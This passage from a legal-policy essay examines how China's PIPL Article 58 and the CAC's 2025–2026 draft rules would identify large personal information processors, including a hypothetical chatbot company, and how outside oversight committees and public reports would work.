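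Counting people instead of users makes the size test much easier to meet. A hotel chain with a million monthly app users and records on 20 million past guests would fall short of both user thresholds but pass the new test. The 10 million figure already appeared in the CAC's rules on compliance audits, which, as Yin notes, require any processor above that level to audit itself every two years. The CAC may have wanted to use the same threshold for both purposes, though it did not explain the choice in its notice.

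The August draft also includes some of what the data-power camp wanted. Under the draft, a large processor must normally complete a valid data transfer request within 30 working days of verifying it. If combining ordinary data produces sensitive information as defined by the PIPL, the company must protect it as sensitive. This requirement is much weaker than the ban on combining data that Zhou wanted. But the draft's criteria for selecting companies do not include turnover or market value, so Yin's objection to markers borrowed from antitrust law does not apply.

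### How a company would get on the list

The August draft relies on companies to come forward. The procedure has four steps:

1. A company that processes the personal information of at least 10 million people assesses whether it also meets the tests of service and impact. If it thinks so, it must declare itself through the CAC's office in its province.
2. The provincial office has 15 working days to check that the application is complete. It then sends the file to the national CAC with a preliminary opinion, or returns it with a list of what is missing.
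3. The CAC decides with the telecommunications regulator, the police and other authorities which companies qualify, and publishes the list.
4. A listed company that believes it has not met the conditions for six months in a row can apply for a change to its status.

If regulators think a company qualifies but has not declared itself, they must urge it to do so. The provisions on declaration do not specify whether regulators can list a company that still refuses. This could matter because the impact test has no numerical threshold, and a company has a reason to judge its own impact modest. The draft also directs regulators to consider the three conditions "comprehensively", which may allow a very strong result on one to make up for a weaker result on another. But only companies that believe they meet all three have to declare.

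A public list would end much of the uncertainty over who has the new duties, but regulators would still have to say which of the listed companies are also gatekeepers under Article 58. A bank or an airline could be on the list without providing a platform, and Article 58 would not then require it to write rules for outside businesses.

China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026) described the rules as a draft on 20 August, and the public had until 7 September 2026 to comment. By early December, the CAC had apparently published neither a final version nor a list. More than five years after the legislature passed Article 58, no company has official confirmation that the article applies to it.

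### A chatbot company with 30 million users

None of the tests mentions AI companies by name. Zhang published both of his articles before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Yin doesn't report any view of Zhang's on whether AI companies could be gatekeepers. The CAC's definition of a large personal information processor does not address this either. The DMA, however, lists virtual assistants as a core platform service, according to Geopolitechs.

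Suppose a Chinese company's only product is a chatbot. It has 30 million registered users, 15 million of whom use it in a given month, and no outside business offers anything through it. No regulator is known to have ruled on such a case, so the answers below are based on analysis of the legal texts.

Under Article 58 as scholars understood it in 2021, the company is very unlikely to be a gatekeeper. Its thirty million users might count as "very many", because the article sets no threshold, but the October 2021 guidelines would not have placed it in either of their top two grades. Its business is also simple. More importantly, it is not one of Zhang's control points and has no outside businesses to supervise, so the duties to write rules for such businesses and to stop serving violators would have nothing to apply to.

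The data-power reading only slightly strengthens the case for treating AI companies as gatekeepers. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, so a chatbot company may know more about its users than many app stores do. But a court or regulator would still have to call the chatbot a "platform service" and the company's single product "complex". Cheng Xiao's proposal for outside ethical supervision of AI does not solve this problem, because it concerns AI that very large platforms develop.

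The result is similar under the 2025 regulations. With 15 million monthly users, the company passes the user test, but it probably fails the requirement to have complex business types.

Under the August 2026 draft, the company would probably qualify. If users register with their phone numbers, it processes the personal information of 30 million people, three times the minimum. The company does not need outside businesses, and a single important service can substitute for several lines of business. It is least certain to meet the impact test. A leak of millions of conversations about illness or confidential work could plausibly affect public health, social stability or the economy, but the company might argue that a consumer chatbot is not that important. If the company concluded that it met the tests, it would have to declare itself. If it decided not to, regulators who disagreed could press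 it to do so.

The answer under Article 58 could change if the company let outside developers offer small programs inside its chatbot, for booking travel or ordering food. The company could then see which user data each program requested and remove a program that misused the data, much as WeChat or Alipay can with a mini-program. This is the position Zhang had in mind, and the company's business would also be more complex. It would still need enough users, but Article 58 doesn't specify how many.

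It is less clear whether a company that sells access to the underlying AI model is a gatekeeper. Thousands of apps might depend on the model, and the company could cut any of them off. But it would know little about the data those apps collected beyond what they sent to the model. It might also be an entrusted party acting on the apps' instructions, whereas Article 58 applies only to processors. The same company could therefore be a processor for its own chatbot and an entrusted party for its business customers.

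The question is simpler for companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which offer chatbots alongside app stores, payment services or marketplaces. Article 58 applies to the company that provides the platform, so such a company could qualify because of its older businesses. Whether its duties would then cover its own chatbot depends on whether gatekeepers have direct duties, which is disputed. On Yin's reading, the duties would concern the outside businesses the company hosts, while Cheng would also have outsiders examine the ethics of the AI it develops.

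## Outside oversight and public reporting

Article 58 gives outsiders two ways to watch a gatekeeper, through the independent body and through the public report. Yin sees these as part of a sequence in which the company regulates itself first, then experts supervise it, then the public does, and the government can intervene if all of that fails.

### Zhang's article on independent bodies

Zhang Xinbao wrote a second article about the outside body, "Research on Independent Supervisory Bodies for Personal Information Protection in Large Internet Platform Enterprises" (大型互联网平台企业个人信息保护独立监督机构研究), in the fourth issue of *Oriental Law* for 2022. Yin cites it on using user numbers to test whether a platform is covered. Yin also cites it for the view that a platform with a proper compliance system can supervise other businesses more actively, and reach more small ones, than if it only stopped serving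 serious violators.

That view suggests Zhang linked the outside body to the policing role he had proposed a year earlier. It leaves unclear how he would have chosen the members or what powers he would have given them, and Yin turns to other scholars on both points. Yang Heqing, the legislative official, compared the members to a company's outside directors and independent supervisors. They should hold no other post in the organisation and have no ties that could affect their judgment. Following Cheng Xiao, Yin would choose experts in technology, economics, law, philosophy, sociology and ethics. They would focus on the compliance system, the platform's rules, major security incidents and the company's social responsibility.

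The statute covers almost none of the details of how the outside oversight body should work. Koh, Dai and Zhang's note for companies, *Data Compliance as a Social Responsibility of Gatekeepers* (2022), listed what was still unclear a year after the law passed: the members' qualifications, the scope of their work, whom they would report to, how far their powers went and whether the job was full-time.

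### Tencent's observers

In December 2018, Tencent launched a white paper on privacy and invited 14 industry experts and academics to act as "privacy observers". Yin considers this an early form of the independent body that Article 58 later required. But Tencent chose the observers itself and had no legal duty to answer them, and Yin mentions no decision that they changed.

After 2021 gatekeepers had a legal duty but little guidance on how to meet it. Article 58 does not require a company to register its independent body or name the members, and the CAC had not announced which companies the article covered. So there is no official record of who complied, and a company could present almost any panel of outside experts as its independent body.

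### The CAC's two drafts

On 12 September 2025, the CAC published a draft of its first detailed rules for the body, which it called a supervision committee. According to Wang Xiaoyu's *Draft regulation boosts personal data protection* (2025), each committee would have at least seven members, at least two-thirds of them outsiders. A committee of seven would need at least five outsiders, so the company's own people could not outvote them.

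The committee's outside members would need professional knowledge of data protection, at least three years of relevant work experience, and no financial or family ties to the platform. All members would serve three-year terms, with a limit of two consecutive terms. The committee would meet at least once every three months and keep regular channels open to the platform's users. Wang Zhicheng, a deputy director of the CAC's data and technology support centre, expected the outside members to act as whistleblowers and quality inspectors, examining a platform's technology and business processes and warning of risky uses of data.

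The August 2026 draft for large personal information processors has a chapter on the committee. Caixin reported that a company would have six months from its designation to set one up, with an outsider in charge. China Briefing adds that the number of members must be odd and that the company must run security background checks on the outsiders. Published accounts of the September text mention none of these requirements. Other changes are easier to trace:

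| | September 2025 draft | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large platforms on an official list | Large personal information processors, with or without a platform |
| Working rules | The platform drafts them and consults the public for at least 15 days | The committee writes them, following CAC requirements attached to the draft |
| Outsiders' pay | Based on hours and workload, with the standards published every year | Standards approved by the board or an equivalent body |
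| Yearly account of the committee's work | Submitted to the local CAC office | Submitted by the company in the first quarter, through the provincial CAC office |

The September entries on working rules and yearly accounts come from Clifford Chance's *China consults on the Provisions on the Establishment of Personal Information Protection* (2025), and the August ones come from China Briefing. The change in working rules could matter a good deal, because a platform that drafts the rules can decide how easily its supervisors call a meeting or obtain a document. Under the August draft, the committee would decide this within limits set by the CAC.

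The August draft's biggest change is in coverage, because a bank or a hotel chain could also need an outside body. The draft cites the PIPL and the Network Data Security Management Regulations as its general basis, but cites no specific provision that supports the extension.

### What the committee would supervise

China Briefing lists eleven areas of supervision in the August draft, the last of them a catch-all for matters that other rules require. Most concern the company's own conduct:

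- its compliance system, audits and risk assessments
- sensitive information and children's data
- security incidents and transfers of data abroad
- automated decisions about people
- individuals' requests and complaints
- the work of the company's data protection officer

Only one item clearly involves other businesses' use of data. The committee would supervise how the company writes and revises its platform rules.

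This is quite different from the narrow reading of Article 58, in which the outside body exists to make a platform's policing of others effective. But the CAC has kept the policing duties, though Reed Smith's summary omits them. For large processors that run platforms, Article 29 of the August draft repeats the duties to write rules for outside businesses and to stop serving serious violators, and adds a duty to report such violations to the authorities. Yet none of the listed areas requires the committee to review a decision to remove a merchant, even if the platform removed the merchant wrongly, although a committee might reach the decision through the platform's rules.

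The August draft requires the protection officer, who must belong to senior management, to report regularly to the committee. The outside members would therefore get their information from someone whose performance they are also meant to judge. Koh and colleagues recommended going further, with direct access to audit reports, complaints and incident records, and authority to order an audit or investigation, which would let a committee check what the officer told it.

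### When the company disagrees

Suppose the committee of a shopping platform finds that the platform keeps customers' location histories for longer than it needs. Under the September 2025 draft, as Wang Xiaoyu describes it, the committee would issue a supervisory opinion, and the platform would have 10 working days to deal with it. The platform could shorten the storage period or explain why it would not. If the committee rejected the explanation, it could report the matter to the provincial CAC office.

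The committee could not delete the data, change the storage period or fine the company. Its power depends on whether the regulator will act on a report and how much the company wants to avoid one. A platform that thinks its provincial regulator is friendly or busy has less reason to do what the committee asks. Even so, a report from five outside experts who have read the company's reasons would give an investigator a much better starting point than an ordinary user's complaint.

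China Briefing and Reed Smith do not mention the 10-day deadline or the committee's right to report in their accounts of the August draft, perhaps because they considered these details. Reed Smith does describe a second route to the regulator, in which the protection officer can go directly to the provincial CAC office if the company ignores the officer's compliance advice without good reason. The officer is likely to know about a problem sooner than a committee that may meet only four times a year, but is also an executive whose career at the company is at stake.

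### Who appoints and pays the members

The weakest point in both drafts is that the company chooses its supervisors. According to China Briefing, companies are responsible for vetting, appointing and paying them. Under the August draft, the company's board or an equivalent body would approve the payment standards. Koh and colleagues had warned against this kind of conflict in 2022, arguing that outsiders should not have to supervise the people who set their pay.

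The drafts include other limits on the company's influence. Under the September text, outside members could receive no other benefits from the platform, and the payment standards would be made public each year. According to Clifford Chance, the platform would also have to verify the members' independence when appointing them, ensure that they remained independent, and publish information about who they were. MLex's *China drafts rules for personal-data oversight committees for large platforms* (2025) notes that the draft also specified when outside members could be dismissed. If the grounds are narrow, this protects members who criticize the platform from being removed during their terms.

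An oversight committee member who wants a second three-year term needs the company's goodwill, and might soften an opinion in the third year to keep it. A single longer term would remove that temptation. Having a consumer association or the regulator appoint members would also remove it, though a committee picked by the CAC would look like a branch of the CAC.

The August draft already brings the committee closer to the state. The company would file the members' details and the working rules with the CAC, and Reed Smith reports that regulators could order a committee dissolved if it fails to function as required. This is a reasonable answer to a company that fills its committee with friends, but it also means the outsiders would depend on the company for their appointment and on the regulator for the committee's survival. They would be well placed to find breaches of the data rules, which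 both the CAC and the public want found, but less able to object if the CAC itself asked a platform for too much personal information. The supervised matters that China Briefing lists do not include requests from the state.

### Regulating a company from the inside

Unlike most regulation, which governs what a company may do, rules on committees and protection officers govern how it organises itself, in the hope that it will make better decisions. In *Data Platform Organizational Structure as an Instrument to Personal Information Protection Compliance*, Zhang Dongyang (2024) examines why the Chinese legislature took this approach and how far the state should be able to go with it.

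On this account, platforms know more than regulators about their own systems and risks, but rules about outward behaviour cannot guarantee that they will use that knowledge to protect people. The state therefore adds an officer, a compliance system and an outside body to try to change how the company makes decisions, so that it looks for risks that officials could not have listed in advance.

Zhang Dongyang finds it hard to say when such intervention goes too far. Chinese administrative lawyers would normally apply the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to serve a legitimate aim and restrict freedom no more than necessary. The principle works when the state bans a specific practice, because a court can compare the harm prevented with the freedom lost. But the effects of a committee are much harder to predict. The legislature's aims are abstract, and nobody yet knows how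 well organisational rules serve the public.

The article therefore proposes adding a test of consistency. The required structure should direct the company towards protecting personal information without damaging its ability to use its own knowledge. A committee that engineers consult before they design a product could pass, but one that only produced paperwork, or made staff afraid to write down a risk, would defeat its purpose.

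The test is sensible, but it requires judging effects that nobody has measured. The drafts would at least create something to measure, since every listed company would have a similar committee and report on its work each year. Zhang Dongyang also wants lawmakers to add detail to the organisational duties in the PIPL itself. The CAC has instead put the detail in its own draft rules, which are easier to revise when a design fails but do not go through the legislature.

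### The public report

Article 58 does not specify the timing or contents of the social responsibility report. The Network Data Security Management Regulations made the report annual for large network platforms from January 2025. It must cover the platform's protective measures and their results, its handling of requests from individuals exercising their rights, and the work of the outside supervisory body. Readers should therefore be able to learn from the report what that body did.

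The August 2026 draft would extend the yearly report to all large processors and require them to publish it in the first half of the following year. The draft's list of minimum contents for the report begins with the company's organisational structure for data protection and its internal management.

Scholars and lawyers have suggested much more for companies to include in their reports. Yin, drawing on a guide by Liu Xinyu, suggests that companies focus on what they do beyond their legal duties, including research, technical safeguards, the handling of security incidents, public lectures and user education. Koh and colleagues suggest performance indicators, such as how many employees the company trained and how many risk assessments it carried out. They also recommend "success stories", modeled on the toy company Lego's material on online safety, and point out that a good report can improve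 a company's brand.

A company could follow much of this advice and still tell readers little about how it uses their data. Outsiders can check some of the suggested contents more easily than others. Readers can confirm a compliance certificate with the body that issued it, look up the committee's members, and compare the report with penalties announced by regulators. Users can test the deletion process by making a request. But if a company reports that it answered 98% of deletion requests on time, readers can't check the figure without access to its records. The number of training sessions is no easier to verify, and even an accurate count would prove little about how well the company protects data.

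The outside committee could make the reports more reliable. Under the August draft, it would supervise the report's publication, among other matters, so its members could check the figures against the company's records before the public sees them. Including the committee's opinions and the company's replies in the report would help further. If the committee had objected to the storage of location histories, for example, readers could see the objection and judge the company's reply. The 2025 regulations require an account of the committee's work but do not explicitly require the text of its opinions.

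Yin defends reporting as a mild alternative to a proposal by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin. Balkin argued that platforms should owe users duties of loyalty like those of a trustee, because platforms know a great deal about users, who have to trust them and cannot supervise them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that company directors already owe such duties to shareholders, whose interest in profit can conflict with users' interest in privacy. Citing their article, Yin adds that users might bring a flood of lawsuits. Yin argues that a public report avoids both problems. Users learn how the company handles their information and can respond, and regulators can use the responses when deciding what to require next.

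This approach avoids those problems but gives users no new right to enforce. Someone who reads in a report that a platform mishandled a leak can complain, leave or sue under the ordinary rules, as before. Reports are more likely to have an effect through journalists, researchers and regulators, who have the time to compare them across years and companies. Common definitions for the main figures would help them, since two platforms may count a "request" or an "incident" differently.

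### Outside supervision of AI ethics

Yin cites a proposal from Cheng Xiao's 2021 commentary on the PIPL for outside ethical supervision of facial recognition and AI. This supervision would go beyond ordinary data protection. Suppose a platform develops cameras that guess shoppers' moods from their faces. Data protection reviewers would check whether the shoppers had consented, whether the company needed the images and how securely it stored them. Even if the system passed, an ethics panel could object that shops should not read customers' emotions to sell them things. Cheng's choice of philosophers, sociologists and ethicists as panel members makes more sense given such questions.

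The CAC's August 2026 draft does not adopt the proposal. It requires large processors to respect social morality and ethics when they handle personal information, but the areas of supervision that China Briefing lists do not include ethical review of new technology. The closest is automated decision-making, where the draft requires that people be able to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a company has attached to them. A committee could check both requirements without judging whether the company should use the system.

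Under separate trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, Chinese organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. The committee must include some outside members, but they need not be a majority. The measures apply based on the kind of research, regardless of the company's size. They address part of Cheng's concern but give the Article 58 body no role.

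Yin's narrower reading would still let regulators add requirements to a gatekeeper's compliance duty as technology develops. Yin notes that the CAC's audit guidelines already cover whether companies use published personal information for online abuse or to spread rumours. But the new requirements would concern the platform's supervision of others. A gatekeeper might have to check the facial recognition in the mini-programs it hosts, while Article 58 would add nothing to the rules for its own laboratory.
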